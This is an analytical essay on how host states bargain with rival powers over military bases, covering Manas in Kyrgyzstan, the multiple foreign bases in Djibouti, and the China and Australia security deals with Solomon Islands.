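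The Kyrgyz parliament received a different account. Its copies of the agreement gave 22 June as the date of signature, and Sarbayev told the deputies that negotiations had started the previous week. The U.S. Embassy in Bishkek's *Manas Update* (2009) reported that they ratified the deal on 25 June by 75 votes to none, with five abstentions. Sarbayev later told an American diplomat that he had worked hard to get Bakiyev's signature over strong Russian objections, according to a second embassy cable, also titled *Manas Update* (2009) and dated 6 July. The agreement came into force on 14 July.

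### What the new price covered

The United States would now pay $60 million a year in rent. It also pledged $36.6 million for an aircraft parking ramp, $30 million for air navigation equipment, $20 million for a development fund, $21.5 million to fight drug trafficking and $10 million to fight terrorism. These pledges total about $118 million, or $178 million with the first year's rent. The $180 million price in a news report by Dzyubenko is therefore the first year's rent plus the pledges, not an annual rent. NATO StratCom COE puts the additional assistance at $150 million, which is more than the total of the itemised pledges.

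Much of the extra money was not new either. According to Nichol, the US government had already appropriated or requested funds for everything except the higher rent.

The rise in rent from $17.4 million to $60 million may also look bigger than it was. The embassy says the $60 million covers both use of the airport and reimbursement for logistics support. In 2008 the lease and the airport and land fees totaled $39.9 million. If the new payment replaced both, the increase was about $20 million a year rather than $43 million. Usenov may have been using the wider measure in February, when he complained that $40 million for the base was far too little.

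In return, Kyrgyzstan got a new name for the base, the Transit Center at Manas. The tankers and troops stayed, but the Kyrgyz government could tell its public and Moscow that the military base had closed. At the talks on 3 April, the Kyrgyz defence minister had insisted on keeping the words "defense" and "military" out of the agreement's title. The American negotiators were flexible about that but resisted limiting Manas to non-military cargo, according to another cable from the U.S. Embassy in Bishkek (2009). In June, Sarbayev said that the agreement covered personnel and non-lethal cargo, but that Kyrgyzstan could not inspect the shipments. Kyrgyzstan therefore could not check the one restriction that might have changed how the base worked.

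### A sincere sale or a bluff?

One reading is that Bakiyev sold the closure to Russia and the Americans then paid to reverse it. Russian and Kyrgyz officials mostly denied any link between the aid and the base, but Kyrgyzstan's ambassador in Washington acknowledged that the aid had influenced the decision. Trend's *Russia seeking US base closure from Kyrgyz leader* (2009) summarises a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant that closure was a "strict condition" of the money. The government also passed a law, which would have been an elaborate step for a bluff, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Kyrgyzstan* reported that several top officials called the decision "final". PONARS Eurasia adds that no domestic debate had preceded the order and that Kyrgyzstan had not raised closure in formal talks with the United States, which makes the order look less like a planned step in a long negotiation.

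Bakiyev may instead have used Russia to get a higher rent from the United States. He had threatened closure in 2005 and settled for more money, and he had been complaining about the result since 2007. Usenov told the ambassador in advance how to interpret the announcement. The secret talks began about six weeks after parliament voted, and the Kyrgyz side accepted the drafts within two weeks. It also lowered its demand from $300 million a year to $60 million, which suggests that the first figure was an opening bid rather than a refusal.

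In February, Erkin Bekbolotov was already acting as a go-between and offering the Americans a cheaper deal. He ran Mina, the base's fuel supplier, which would lose its business if the base closed. He told the House Subcommittee on National Security and Foreign Affairs that he had called the president's son, Maksim Bakiyev, soon after the announcement and suggested turning the base into a transport hub. Maksim said the government could accept this if the Americans doubled the rent to $35 million and gave up some privileges for their personnel. Bekbolotov wrote to the Pentagon's fuel agency to arrange a meeting on 19 February, the day parliament voted for closure.

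Bekbolotov presented the hub as his own idea, but Usenov had asked for the same change of status on 2 February, before the announcement. Eurasianet's *Kyrgyzstan* reported that Maksim later claimed credit for keeping the base open. He refused to speak to the investigators, who could not establish what he wanted from the deal. If his $35 million referred only to the lease, adding the airport and land fees brings the total to $57.5 million, close to the final price.

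Some Russian experts had a third explanation, in which Kyrgyzstan played little part. Fyodor Lukyanov, a foreign policy editor, told *The Christian Science Monitor* that Moscow was inviting Washington to negotiate with it about all of Central Asia. That may describe Russia's aims, but the United States made its deal with Kyrgyzstan, and Russia objected to it.

The evidence best fits a government that was happy to be paid by both Russia and the United States. According to Kommersant's source, Russia's condition was an official announcement that Kyrgyzstan was giving up its obligations to the Americans. Bakiyev made the announcement and got the money, while his officials remained open to offers for the base. The threat to the Americans was still real, because the law was in force and the 180-day period had begun. If Washington had refused to pay more, the base would probably have closed in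 August.

Russia made the mistake of paying most of the usable money before the Americans left. The only large sum it still held back was the credit for the dam, which Kyrgyz leaders evidently valued less than the American rent or doubted they would ever receive. US officials had encouraged such doubts in February by warning that the Russian offer might be hollow.

### Fuel and the fall of Bakiyev

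Russia also had leverage because its refineries supplied most of the base's fuel. Mina and its sister company Red Star believed that Russia banned exports of jet fuel for foreign military use, so they disguised the purchases. A local company ordered fuel for civil aviation from a Siberian refinery. The Kyrgyz civil aviation department certified that civilian aircraft would use it, and the refinery took the certificate to the Russian export agency for approval.

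Chuck Squires, Mina's director of operations, said that in some months the base used more fuel than Moscow's airport. He and Bekbolotov both thought the Russians must have known where the fuel was going. Bekbolotov said he had discussed it with senior people at GazpromNeft, a subsidiary of the state gas company Gazprom. If they were right, Russian state companies were profiting from the base while the Russian government was paying to have it closed.

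The fuel supply began to slow in the summer of 2009, after the new agreement. The Russian parliament and security service both looked into where the fuel was going, and in July the Kyrgyz prime minister had to write to Gazprom's chairman asking for 13 million gallons a month for the republic's aviation. On 1 April 2010 Russia imposed a tariff of $193.50 a ton on fuel exports to Kyrgyzstan, and within days fuel prices there rose by up to 30%.

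Less than a week after the tariff began, protests against Bakiyev turned violent. Crowds stormed the presidential palace, 68 people died in two days, and Bakiyev later fled the country. It is hard to say how much the tariff contributed, because the protesters were also angry about a flawed election, repression and corruption. It is also unclear whether Russia was punishing him over the base. The head of the Kyrgyz oil traders' association attributed the tariff to Russian anger at lost tax revenue on the diverted fuel.

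The new interim government accused the United States of using the fuel contracts to bribe Bakiyev. Congressional staff investigated for eight months and found no credible evidence of financial links between his family and Mina or Red Star, but they did not carry out a full audit, and Kyrgyz prosecutors would not share their findings. NATO StratCom COE, however, writes that Bakiyev's regime, like Akayev's, captured lucrative payments from the base. The congressional investigators' firmest criticism was that the Pentagon had awarded the companies billions of dollars in contracts without knowing who owned them. In 2009 it gave Mina a contract worth about $600 million without competition, on national security grounds.

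The suspicion did political damage even without proof. Roza Otunbayeva, who led the interim government, raised the contracts with President Barack Obama in person. She wanted a state company to supply the base in partnership with Gazprom. The Moscow Times' *United States Kyrgyzstan Sign Air Base Supply Accord* (2011) reported that the United States signed an accord in February 2011 that let a Kyrgyz state company provide up to half of the fuel, with the money going to the state budget. The accord made the payments easier to see, but the planned partnership also gave a Russian state company a more formal role in supplying the base.

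### Closure in 2014

Otunbayeva's government kept the Americans at Manas by extending the lease, which renewed automatically each year unless one side objected, RFE/RL reported. The next president, Almazbek Atambayev, won election in October 2011 after promising to close the base when the agreement ran out in 2014. He argued that a civilian airport should not host a military base.

In 2012 Russia agreed to write off $489 million of Kyrgyz debt. Atambayev had promised the year before to close the base, so the write-off cannot have bought his promise, but it gave him a reason to keep it. Russia was also pressing Kyrgyzstan to join the Eurasian Economic Union, its customs and labour market. By 2014 remittances, mostly from workers in Russia, were equal to 30% of Kyrgyz GDP, more than any rent the United States could plausibly have paid.

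The Americans tried to delay the closure but had less reason to outbid Russia than in 2009, when they were sending more troops to Afghanistan. Their combat mission there was due to end in 2014. The base closed on 3 June that year.

### What the money bought

The United States paid about $300 million in rent for five more years at Manas, at most $213 million more than it would have paid under the 2006 terms. Those years included the largest American deployments of the Afghan war. By late 2010, nearly 100,000 US troops were in Afghanistan, and an average of 3,500 coalition troops passed through Manas every day. At that point the base was worth far more to Washington than the extra rent.

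Russia spent $450 million in 2009, and Kyrgyzstan announced that it would close the base, but the base stayed open under a new name for another five years. It closed after further debt relief and years of pressure, though it might have closed anyway because the war in Afghanistan was ending.

Kyrgyzstan collected money from both Russia and the United States. NATO StratCom COE estimates that Kyrgyzstan received at least $318 million in direct investment from the United States over the life of the base. The annual rents add up to roughly $360 million, and neither figure includes the fuel trade. Russia and Kyrgyzstan signed a new agreement for the Kambarata-1 dam in 2012, but Russia never built it, and the Kyrgyz parliament cancelled the agreement in 2016.

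## Renting to rival powers at once in Djibouti

At Manas, Russia wanted the American base shut and the United States wanted it open, so only one of them could get what it had paid for. Djibouti avoids that conflict by renting each power its own site. France, the United States, Japan, Italy and China all have bases in the country, which is the size of New Jersey and has about a million people. The American and Chinese bases are only a few miles apart.

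Djibouti can rent to rival powers at once because one navy's use of the country leaves most of its value to the others. Its main attraction is its location beside the Bab el-Mandeb Strait, and a Japanese patrol aircraft flying from there doesn't stop an Italian ship from docking. The later tenants also had an uncontroversial reason to come, because pirates off Somalia threatened everyone's merchant ships in the late 2000s. Japan, Italy and China could each present a base as protection for trade.

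### Five tenants and what they pay

France set up its base in 1883 as the colonial power and stayed after Djibouti became independent in 1977. According to Masuda (2023), in *Competition of Foreign Military Bases and the Survival Strategies of Djibouti*, the French force shrank from 4,300 people in 1978 to 1,450, the minimum that a 2011 treaty allows. As the force shrank, the Djiboutian government saw the risk of depending on France alone. The United States arrived in 2002 to fight terrorism and took over Camp Lemonnier, an old French Foreign Legion camp beside the capital's airport. Japan followed in 2011 with its first overseas base since the Second World War, Italy in 2013, and China in 2017 with its first overseas base ever.

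Sources give different figures for the rents. Masuda, who worked in Djibouti for Japan's aid agency, compiled a list of them from press reports. Djibouti's finance minister, Ilyas Dawaleh, gave similar figures in 2017, which Al Jazeera's *‘Our geography is our oil’* repeats. Higher figures come from NANHRI, a network of African human rights institutions, from TRT Afrika's *Cold War on the Red Sea*, and from *Foreign military bases in Djibouti*, an online encyclopedia article. The amounts below are in millions of dollars a year.

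| Tenant | Base since | Masuda | Dawaleh, 2017 | Other figures |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| France | 1883 | 40 | 30 | NANHRI: about 30 |
| United States | 2002 | 63 | 65 | NANHRI: about 70 |
| Japan | 2011 | 3.5 | just over 3 | |
| Italy | 2013 | 2.5 | just over 3 | TRT Afrika: 22.6 |
| China | 2017 | 20 | 20 | NANHRI: about 30; *Foreign military bases in Djibouti*: 94 |
| Total | | 129 | about 121 | NANHRI: over 200; *Foreign military bases in Djibouti*: about 300 |

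The most believable figure for China's rent is $20 million, because the minister responsible for collecting it gave the same number. The encyclopedia article gives $94 million, but it describes this as China's annual "costs", which may cover more than the lease.

The individual payments don't add up to the high totals. NANHRI's figures for the United States, France and China add up to $130 million, so Japan, Italy and a few small detachments would have to pay more than $70 million between them. Even if China paid $94 million and Italy $22.6 million, Masuda's total would rise only to about $223 million, well short of $300 million. A total of $120 million to $130 million is also consistent with the Congressional Research Service's *Djibouti* (2022), which reports over $125 million a year in rents and related revenue, and with Borowicz's range of $119 million to $128 million.

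France and Djibouti renewed their defence pact in 2024, after Masuda and Dawaleh gave their figures, so the French rent may have changed since.

### A higher rent before the rival arrived

The 2014 deal that doubled the American rent came amid rumours of Chinese and Russian military facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. China did not announce its base until November 2015, so the rent rose while a Chinese base was still only a possibility.

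The rent increase also had causes other than competition between rival powers. Borowicz attributes it to the growth of American operations at the camp. Labour unrest was another factor. In 2013 a new American contractor decided to lay off hundreds of Djiboutian workers and bring in cheaper foreign labour. Miles and Blankenship describe weeks of strikes and protests at the base, just before the two governments renegotiated the lease. Such unrest can help a host government ask for more rent, regardless of China's plans.

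If the Americans hoped that paying about $30 million more a year would keep China out, they were disappointed within three years. Joyce and Blankenship identified two mechanisms in Djibouti, denial and information. Paying for denial did little to stop China, but a host that has learned what its site is worth can use that knowledge in the next negotiation. By the time the Chinese moved in, the 20-year lease had already fixed the American rent until 2034, which limited what Djibouti could gain from that knowledge in the meantime.

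Masuda reports that Djibouti refused bases to Iran and Russia. According to NANHRI, it rejected Russia citing the danger of becoming "a terrain of proxy war". An Iranian base would have antagonised Saudi Arabia and the United States, and Djibouti could have lost more from its existing partners than Iran would have paid. China was a better prospect because the United States disliked its arrival but was not prepared to leave over it.

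Masuda cites the researcher Jean-Luc Martineau, who warns that refusing both Iran and Russia makes Djibouti look like a partner of the Arab and Western states. Djibouti has been less strict with Iran's Arab rivals. Masuda lists a forthcoming Saudi base, with a question mark beside its rent of $145 million. That rent would more than double the country's base income, but Samhan (2026), in *Yibuti, la base militar del mundo que vela por más del 16%*, still counted five foreign bases in October 2026.

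### Small rents and large loans

Masuda's total of $129 million in base rents was 18% of the Djiboutian government's revenue and donations in 2020, but only about 4% of GDP, which was $3.4 billion. Ports and related trade produced nearly half of GDP, about twelve times the rents. Most of that business depends on Ethiopia, a landlocked neighbour of more than 110 million people that sends about 90% of its trade through Djibouti.

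Because Djibouti has several tenants, it can survive losing any one of them, though the loss would hurt. If the United States left, Djibouti would lose about half of its base income, or 9% of its revenue and donations. Losing the Chinese rent would cost it under 3% of revenue and donations.

China's influence comes mostly from its loans. Larry Andre, a former US ambassador, told Al Jazeera that the Chinese base was part of a "package deal" with a new railway to Ethiopia. Chinese firms also invested in the ports, and Djibouti took on a major loan that it later renegotiated. Masuda puts Chinese investment at about $600 million for the railway and $500 million for the Doraleh Multipurpose Port. Both opened in 2017, the same year as the base. Most of the Chinese finance was in commercial loans, while the other big donors mostly gave aid on easier terms.

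By 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service, Djibouti's external public debt was over $2.5 billion, about two-thirds of GDP, and China held most of it. Djibouti therefore owed China at least $1.25 billion, more than sixty years of the rent it paid for its base. Debt payments were due to triple that year to almost 5% of GDP, or close to $190 million, more than all five bases combined paid.

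So the $20 million rent greatly understates China's importance to Djibouti. China is also a major creditor, so a Djiboutian government that quarrelled with it would have to worry about its debts as well as the rent. But China has lent Djibouti so much that it also has something to lose if the country defaults.

### Life next door

Rivals who share a small country can watch and annoy each other. In 2018 the United States accused China of pointing lasers from its base at American military aircraft, and reported minor eye injuries to at least two pilots. China denied it. Both forces stayed, however, and US Africa Command described them as "coexisting".

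Closer surveillance may be a bigger problem for the Americans than lasers. Reuters' *China's Djibouti base upgrades should boost its monitoring reach, report says* (2026) describes satellite images that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published in September. They show new antennas and satellite communications equipment at the Chinese base, which should help China monitor military activity across the Middle East and Africa. In the bargaining model, the first tenant's rent fell when a neighbour was watching it. There is no sign of such a cut in Djibouti, but the American rent isn't due for renegotiation until the 2030s.

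The tenants also compete with the host for space. Masuda reports that Djibouti wants to turn the district around the French naval base into upmarket offices, while France wants to keep its site at the tip of the peninsula. Foreign military aircraft share the international airport with civilian flights. After an American aircraft crashed there in April 2018, the Djiboutian government stopped US military flights until the two sides had investigated the crash together.

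That order shows that a small host can restrain a superpower's daily operations, at least briefly. The host's control over how the bases are used in war is less certain. In late 2021, as Ethiopia's civil war worsened, American officers suggested that US forces could attack Ethiopia from Djibouti. The Djiboutian foreign minister replied on Twitter that this was "not going to happen". Masuda doubts that the government could have prevented it, and notes that the foreign forces are not obliged to explain their operations to their host.

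### The seizure of the Doraleh terminal

Djibouti has treated DP World, a port operator owned by the government of Dubai, much more harshly than any of its military tenants. In 2006 it gave the company a 30-year concession for a new container terminal at Doraleh, about five miles from the old port. A joint company, owned two-thirds by Djibouti's state port company and one-third by DP World, held the concession. DP World finished the terminal in 2009 and ran it.

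Relations between Djibouti and DP World worsened from about 2012, around the time China Merchants, a Chinese state-owned group, bought nearly a quarter of the state port company. In 2014 Djibouti went to arbitration in London to cancel DP World's concession, alleging that the company had bribed the former head of the port authority, Abdourahman Boreh, to get good terms. The arbitrators rejected the claim in February 2017.

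In November 2017 Djibouti passed a law on strategic infrastructure contracts that allowed the government to demand new terms and to end a contract unilaterally if the other side would not agree. On 22 February 2018 President Ismaïl Omar Guelleh terminated the concession by decree, and the state took over the terminal. Masuda writes that a Chinese company later received operational control, although the government had set up a state company to run the terminal.

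DP World won most of the arbitration that followed. In the summer of 2018 the London arbitrators held that the concession was still valid and that the new law could not cancel it. An English court also barred the state port company from interfering in the joint company's management. Djibouti responded in September by nationalising the port company's two-thirds share, which transferred it directly to the government.

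In 2019 the arbitrators ordered Djibouti to pay $385 million plus interest for violating the terminal's exclusive rights by developing other container facilities with China Merchants. They added $148 million for unpaid royalties. Before interest, the total was $533 million, more than four years of rent from all the bases. In January 2020 another ruling required Djibouti to restore DP World's rights under the concession.

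The awards have been hard to enforce. The damages belonged to the joint company, and Djibouti now owned two-thirds of it. When lawyers acting in the company's name asked an American court to enforce an award, Djibouti objected that the company's administrator, appointed by a Djiboutian court, had never authorised them. The court ruled in the lawyers' favour, but in 2024 a US appeals court threw out that judgment and sent the case back for a decision on whether they had been authorised. In 2025 arbitrators dismissed a separate DP World claim of about $682 million against the state port company. DP World has not got the terminal back, and Djibouti is not known to have paid the damages.

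No military tenant left over the seizure. The American lease continued, China kept its new base, and France later renewed its pact. This shows that a host can take one foreigner's asset without driving the others away, but it doesn't show that Djibouti would dare to seize a base. The United Arab Emirates, to which Dubai belongs, was not one of the five tenants, so it had no base to withdraw, and it had no troops stationed at the terminal. Camp Lemonnier has some 4,000 American personnel, and the United States could respond to a seizure there with much more than a request for arbitration.

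The Emirates still found a way to hurt Djibouti, by backing its competitors. Quartz reported in 2017, before the seizure, that the dispute had pushed them to fund ports and bases in Eritrea and in Somaliland, a breakaway region of Somalia that borders Djibouti. DP World developed the Somaliland port of Berbera, which could take some of Ethiopia's trade from Djibouti and become another site for foreign forces. That competition may eventually cost Djibouti more than the unpaid awards.

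### The war with Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 made hosting the Americans much more dangerous. Iran struck several Gulf states that host US forces. It destroyed US Navy facilities in Bahrain and disabled an air operations centre in Qatar, according to *Pentagon Fears Drone Attacks on U.S. and Foreign Bases* (Turse 2026). By mid-March, *US-Israel war against Iran* (Africanews 2026) described Camp Lemonnier as a possible next target. *The Red Sea* (Abdi) reported that Iran's Fars news agency had called the air base in Djibouti a legitimate target after claims that US marines had passed through it on their way to the Middle East.

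The fighting then moved closer to Djibouti. In July the Houthis, the Iranian-aligned movement that controls much of Yemen, declared a blockade of Bab el-Mandeb. The War Zone's *Houthis’ stranglehold on strategic Bab al-Mandab Strait grows stronger* placed them on Perim Island, about 13 miles from Djibouti, in September. Samhan reports that forces loyal to the internationally recognised Yemeni government had retaken control of the strait by early October. Djibouti itself does not appear to have been attacked.

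Djibouti's government took no visible side. In late July, Dawan Africa's *Djibouti warns against unilateral tolls on Bab el-Mandeb Strait shipping* (2026) reported a statement defending free navigation and opposing any unilateral toll on ships. Djibouti was also careful in 2024, when it stayed out of the American-led coalition that was bombing the Houthis, according to Africanews' *Djibouti steps up coast guard patrols amidst the Red Sea crisis* (2024). In Asharq Al-Awsat's *Commander of Djibouti Coastguard*, the commander said the foreign bases were "symbolic" and had no part in the trouble at sea. That claim is useful to a host government but hard to reconcile with Camp Lemonnier's role as a platform for counterterrorism missions in the Middle East.

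### Do many tenants protect a host?

One argument for hosting rival powers is that the presence of their troops makes a country riskier to attack. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Could Iran target a U.S. Military Base in Djibouti?* points out that a badly aimed strike on Camp Lemonnier could hit the Chinese, French, Japanese or Italian base instead. Iran has bought Chinese air defence technology and would not want to kill Chinese sailors. On this view, renting to China gave Djibouti some protection from the enemies of the United States, even though China never promised to defend it.

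A mixed set of tenants might deter an attacker, but only if it includes a country that the attacker doesn't want to harm, and only if the bases are close enough together that a missed strike could hit that country's base. Iran attacked Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates even though Bahrain had a British naval base as well as an American one and the Emirates hosted French forces. Neither country had an acknowledged Chinese base. The United States had objected to a suspected Chinese military site in the Emirates in 2021 and got the construction stopped.

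Even then, Djibouti's escape is weak evidence for the theory. The country is about 1,500 miles from Iran, farther than many of the Gulf bases. The Houthis are much closer, but they had agreed a ceasefire with the United States before the war. Semafor's *Why the Horn of Africa could become the next front* suggests that this might explain their early caution. Djibouti's refusal to join the bombing in 2024 may also have helped. The Chinese base could have contributed to any of this, but there is no way to tell how much.

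Foreign bases can help protect Djibouti from attack without committing the tenants to fight for it. When Eritrean troops crossed the northern border in 2008, France and the United States had forces in Djibouti, but Masuda reports that both were reluctant to send them to the border. Qatar, which had no base there, mediated and later posted troops. France is the only tenant with a clause obliging it to help defend the country, and President Nicolas Sarkozy tried to remove that clause during the 2011 treaty talks. Japan, Italy and China had not yet arrived in 2008, but there is little reason to think they would have been keener to fight Eritrea.

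The foreign forces can also attract attacks. Al-Shabaab, a Somali Islamist group, bombed Djibouti's capital in 2014 and objected to French training of Djiboutian troops for the fighting in Somalia. Masuda credits American operations in Somalia with preventing further attacks, and counts about 200 ground operations from the US base in 2017 and 2018. Masuda's explanation is plausible, but the operations also give al-Shabaab a reason to attack.

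Hosting rivals has worked better as protection against dependence. No single tenant can threaten to withdraw all of Djibouti's base income, and a power that left would leave its rivals in place. Each therefore has a reason to tolerate Djibouti seizing a port terminal or temporarily grounding its aircraft. This protection lasts only while every tenant would rather share the country than pay or force Djibouti to expel the others. The Middle East Forum's *What Does the Iran War Mean for Djibouti’s Future Strategy?* similarly argues that the arrangement depends on limited tension between the great powers. Piracy gave them a common enemy, but a crisis between China and the United States would make their neighbouring bases targets.

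The tenants also need a good reason to stay. The political scientist Federico Donelli told Al Jazeera that the United States puts up with the Chinese presence because it has no better option at the moment. The Pentagon has spent almost $1 billion upgrading Camp Lemonnier and its surroundings, and would have to abandon that investment if it moved. But Somaliland has offered Berbera to the United States in the hope of recognition, and in December 2025 Israel became the first UN member state to recognise the region as independent. According to the Nordic Africa Institute's *Researcher* (2026), an Israeli base near Berbera would be a heavy financial blow to Djibouti. An American move there would be worse, because Djibouti would lose its largest rent and be left with China, its largest creditor, as the only superpower on its soil.

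## Buying and undoing a security pact in Solomon Islands

Unlike in Djibouti, where foreign powers pay for bases they already use, China and Australia have competed in Solomon Islands over a base that nobody has built. The country is an archipelago of fewer than 900,000 people, about 2,000 kilometres northeast of Australia, on the sea route between Australia and the United States. In 2022 its government signed a security pact with China, and Australia feared that a Chinese naval base would follow. On 25 November 2026 a new government signed a treaty with Australia that rules out any foreign bases.

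In 2022, China mainly offered Solomon Islands protection rather than rent. The country has no armed forces, and its governments have repeatedly needed foreign police and soldiers to restore order, so a power that can supply them can offer that help in exchange for access.

### The switch from Taiwan and the riots of 2021

Australia had long been the main source of this help. In 2003, after more than four years of ethnic violence, it led a regional mission to the islands that stayed until 2017. That August, Australia and Solomon Islands signed an agreement letting Australian police and troops return quickly in an emergency. The prime minister of Solomon Islands was then Manasseh Sogavare, whose government later signed the pact with China.

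In 2019 Sogavare's government switched its recognition from Taiwan to Beijing. He said the switch would bring more economic benefits than ties with Taiwan had, according to *A security agreement between China and Solomon Islands could impact stability*, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. More than 90% of Solomon Islands' extractive resources, by weight, already went to China that year. The switch met fierce opposition in parliament, and Malaita, the most populous province, kept its own links with Taiwan.

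In November 2021 rioters attacked the Chinatown district of Honiara, the capital. Four people died and the riots destroyed more than 70 businesses. The Lowy Institute commentary describes the switch to Beijing as one trigger, but says the deeper causes were provincial rivalries, economic problems and other domestic grievances. Sogavare asked Australia for help. Australian forces arrived in less than 24 hours, according to *Solomon Islands*, the Australian foreign ministry's account of the relationship. Papua New Guinea, Fiji and New Zealand also sent personnel. China later sent anti-riot equipment and police officers to train the local force in public order.

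Sogavare therefore already had a protector that could come within a day. In *The China–Solomon Islands Security Agreement*, Kelly suggests that a government in his position might want another because Australia might hesitate to send troops for a prime minister who was holding on to power illegally or facing a largely peaceful uprising, whereas China might not. China might also be more willing to help keep a pro-Taiwan party out of office. Kelly does not attribute these motives to Sogavare. There were also more ordinary motives, since the pact could bring in Chinese investment and gave Solomon Islands leverage to ask Australia for more aid and for security help with fewer conditions.

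In terms of the bargaining model, the pact gave Sogavare an outside option. If Australia refused to help in the next crisis, or attached conditions, he could ask China instead.

### The leak and the signing

A draft of the pact leaked in March 2022. According to the Lowy Institute commentary, an adviser to Daniel Suidani, Malaita's premier, leaked it days before parliament was due to sit. Although the leak came from an opponent of the government, it gave Australia proof that the rival offer was real and showed what China wanted.

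Australia was about to hold an election, and its prime minister, Scott Morrison, warned of "red lines". In April he sent the minister for the Pacific, Zed Seselja, to Honiara. Seselja asked Sogavare to consider not signing (Taipei Times, 2022), but Sogavare was not persuaded. He insisted that he had no intention of asking China to build a base. In July he said this was because a foreign base would expose the country to military strikes (The Vibes, *Solomon Islands says hosting foreign base would make it military target*, 2022).

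Sources differ on when the two governments signed the pact. Kelly places the formal signing during a Pacific tour by China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, that began on 26 May. However, most reports in 2026 gave early 2027 as the expiry date of the five-year pact. Some specified April, which implies that it was signed in April 2022.

### What the leaked draft allowed

The final text is still secret, so everything known in detail about the terms comes from the draft. Kelly writes that "knowledgeable sources" consider the final text not significantly different from the draft, but outsiders cannot check this.

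Article 1 of the draft offered the Solomon Islands government protection by letting it ask China to send police, armed police or soldiers. These forces could maintain social order, protect lives and property, help after disasters, or carry out "other tasks" that both sides agreed on.

The other half of Article 1 allowed China, "according to its own needs" and with Solomon Islands' consent, to make ship visits, stop over, resupply its vessels, and use its forces to protect Chinese personnel and major projects.

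The 2017 agreement with Australia, the only other deployment agreement the country had at the time, is a useful comparison:

| | Leaked Chinese draft, 2022 | Australian agreement, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Just over 4 pages | More than 12 pages |
| Help that Solomon Islands requests | Article 3: written request stating the security situation, the type and number of forces, their duties and the length of the mission | Formal procedures for starting and ending a deployment |
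| Activity for the foreign power's own needs | Ship visits, resupply, protection of its people and projects | No equivalent |
| Command and legal arrangements | Not set out | Set out |
| Disclosure | Article 5: only with the other side's written consent | Tabled in the Australian Parliament in October 2017 |

Kelly's main complaint is that the detailed procedure in Article 3 did not apply to activity that China initiated. For that, the draft required only "consent" from the foreign ministry or from the ministry or service responsible for police and national security. The draft set no required form or time limit for this consent, so a ministry could have given Chinese ships blanket permission to come and go.

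Kelly also writes that the pact allowed naval visits "at China's discretion", which overstates China's power if visits needed Solomon Islands' consent, since the government could then have refused them. The weakness was that a single ministry could approve a visit quietly, and the public might never know.

Article 5 made that more likely by barring each side from disclosing "cooperation information" to a third party without the other's written consent. In Kelly's reading, this kept the details from the Solomon Islands parliament and public as well as from Australia, because anything parliament or the public learned would in practice reach everyone. The clause might even have kept the existence of a Chinese deployment secret.

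Kelly thinks China could have acquired a base without asking for one or having a minister sign a base agreement. It could have paid for docks, fuel stores and warehouses that served both merchant ships and its navy, then sent forces to guard them as Chinese projects. Each step would have looked commercial or protective. A Chinese state company had already signed a memorandum in 2019 to upgrade nearly three dozen airfields.

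### What China had obtained by 2026

China had not built a base by the time of the Australian treaty, but it had police trainers in Honiara and permission in principle for police deployments and naval visits. The pact may not have provided the trainers, although ABC News' *Solomon Islands signs treaty with Australia that checks China's influence* (2026) says it did. Chinese police were training the local force before the pact existed, and Kelly says that the draft did not cover training, which came under a separate 2019 agreement.

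The pact did not displace Australia either. Sogavare asked the force that had arrived after the riots to stay for the Pacific Games in 2023 and the elections of April 2024, so his government was still turning to its neighbours when it needed large numbers of foreign personnel. More than 1,600 Australian police and military personnel served in the force before it left in August 2024.

China also failed to extend its security role across the region. In May 2022 Wang Yi offered Pacific countries a joint plan that included cooperation on policing and cybersecurity. David Panuelo, president of the Federated States of Micronesia, warned other leaders that it would bring them under Beijing's influence and could draw them into a war over Taiwan. The ten countries at the meeting declined to sign.

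The pact still had some value to China. It gave China a legal route to a presence where it had none before, at no known rent. The secrecy clause makes it hard to tell whether China ever used that route for more than it announced, although a permanent garrison or naval base would have been difficult to hide.

### Australia raises its offer

Anthony Albanese's government took office in Australia in May 2022. It promised an extra A$525 million in development aid for the Pacific, and its foreign minister, Penny Wong, visited the region eight times in nine months. Kelly warned that Australia would never win a "dollar-for-dollar competition" with China and should concentrate on what it did better, such as strengthening government institutions.

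Australia made its next big offer in December 2024, when Albanese and Jeremiah Manele, who had succeeded Sogavare as prime minister, announced a package to expand the Solomon Islands police force, with a new police academy in Honiara. Daily Maverick (2026) puts Australia's contribution at more than $100 million. Australia was now offering more of the same police assistance that China had first used to gain a security role in the country. A bigger local force would also make a prime minister less dependent on police from any other country in the next riot.

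Matthew Wale became prime minister on 15 May 2026. He was deeply sceptical of China as a security partner, and he chose Canberra for his first foreign visit. On 3 June he and Albanese agreed to negotiate a comprehensive treaty. Albanese said Solomon Islands had asked for the treaty, and he promised help with energy prices and recovery from a cyclone.

Wale nearly lost his job during the talks. His home affairs minister, Manasseh Maelanga, brought a motion of no confidence, and Wale had to fly home from a regional summit in Palau hours after landing. That week Australia's high commissioner, Jeffrey Roach, sent the deputy prime minister, Francis Sade, a message setting out what Australia was prepared to pay. The message leaked, and *Australia strikes in-principle agreement with Solomon Islands for new treaty*, an ABC report reprinted by Samoa News Hub, gives the details.

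Roach offered an additional A$280 million over two years and A$700 million after that. About A$142 million was for free education, the main campaign promise of Wale's party. Australia would also put money into constituency funds, which members of parliament spend in their own districts. Each of the 50 constituencies would get about A$870,000 before the end of 2026 and A$500,000 in each of the following two years, for a total of roughly A$43 million in the first year and A$25 million a year after that.

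Roach hoped that both countries could "hold steady" and conclude the treaty before the November budget session. He did not endorse Wale, and Sade described the message as a routine, non-political update. But the message told a government fighting for survival that every MP's district stood to gain if the treaty went ahead. Maelanga withdrew his motion after the government won back several defectors and recruited some opposition members. There is no direct evidence that the Australian money changed anyone's vote.

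Australian specialists disagreed about whether this was wise. James Batley of the Australian National University said the constituency money showed that Australia would do "whatever it takes", and thought the risks of corruption were real but manageable. Tess Newton Cain of Griffith University thought Australia was trying to pick winners and that Wale could suffer if voters saw him as Australia's man. Her objection seems stronger if the aim is to keep China out for decades, because a deal associated with one prime minister gives his successor a reason to attack it.

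### The treaty of 25 November 2026

The two governments' joint statement calls Australia the "primary security partner" of Solomon Islands and says there will be no foreign military or security base there. Solomon Times' *Treaty with Australia rules out foreign bases and promises more work* (2026) reports that Article 5 of the treaty requires Solomon Islands to keep its airports, ports, energy, digital and telecommunications infrastructure free from militarisation, foreign interference and unauthorised access. Solomon Islands must also prevent the use of its territory for a foreign base. This ban addresses Kelly's fear that commercial docks could grow into a naval base.

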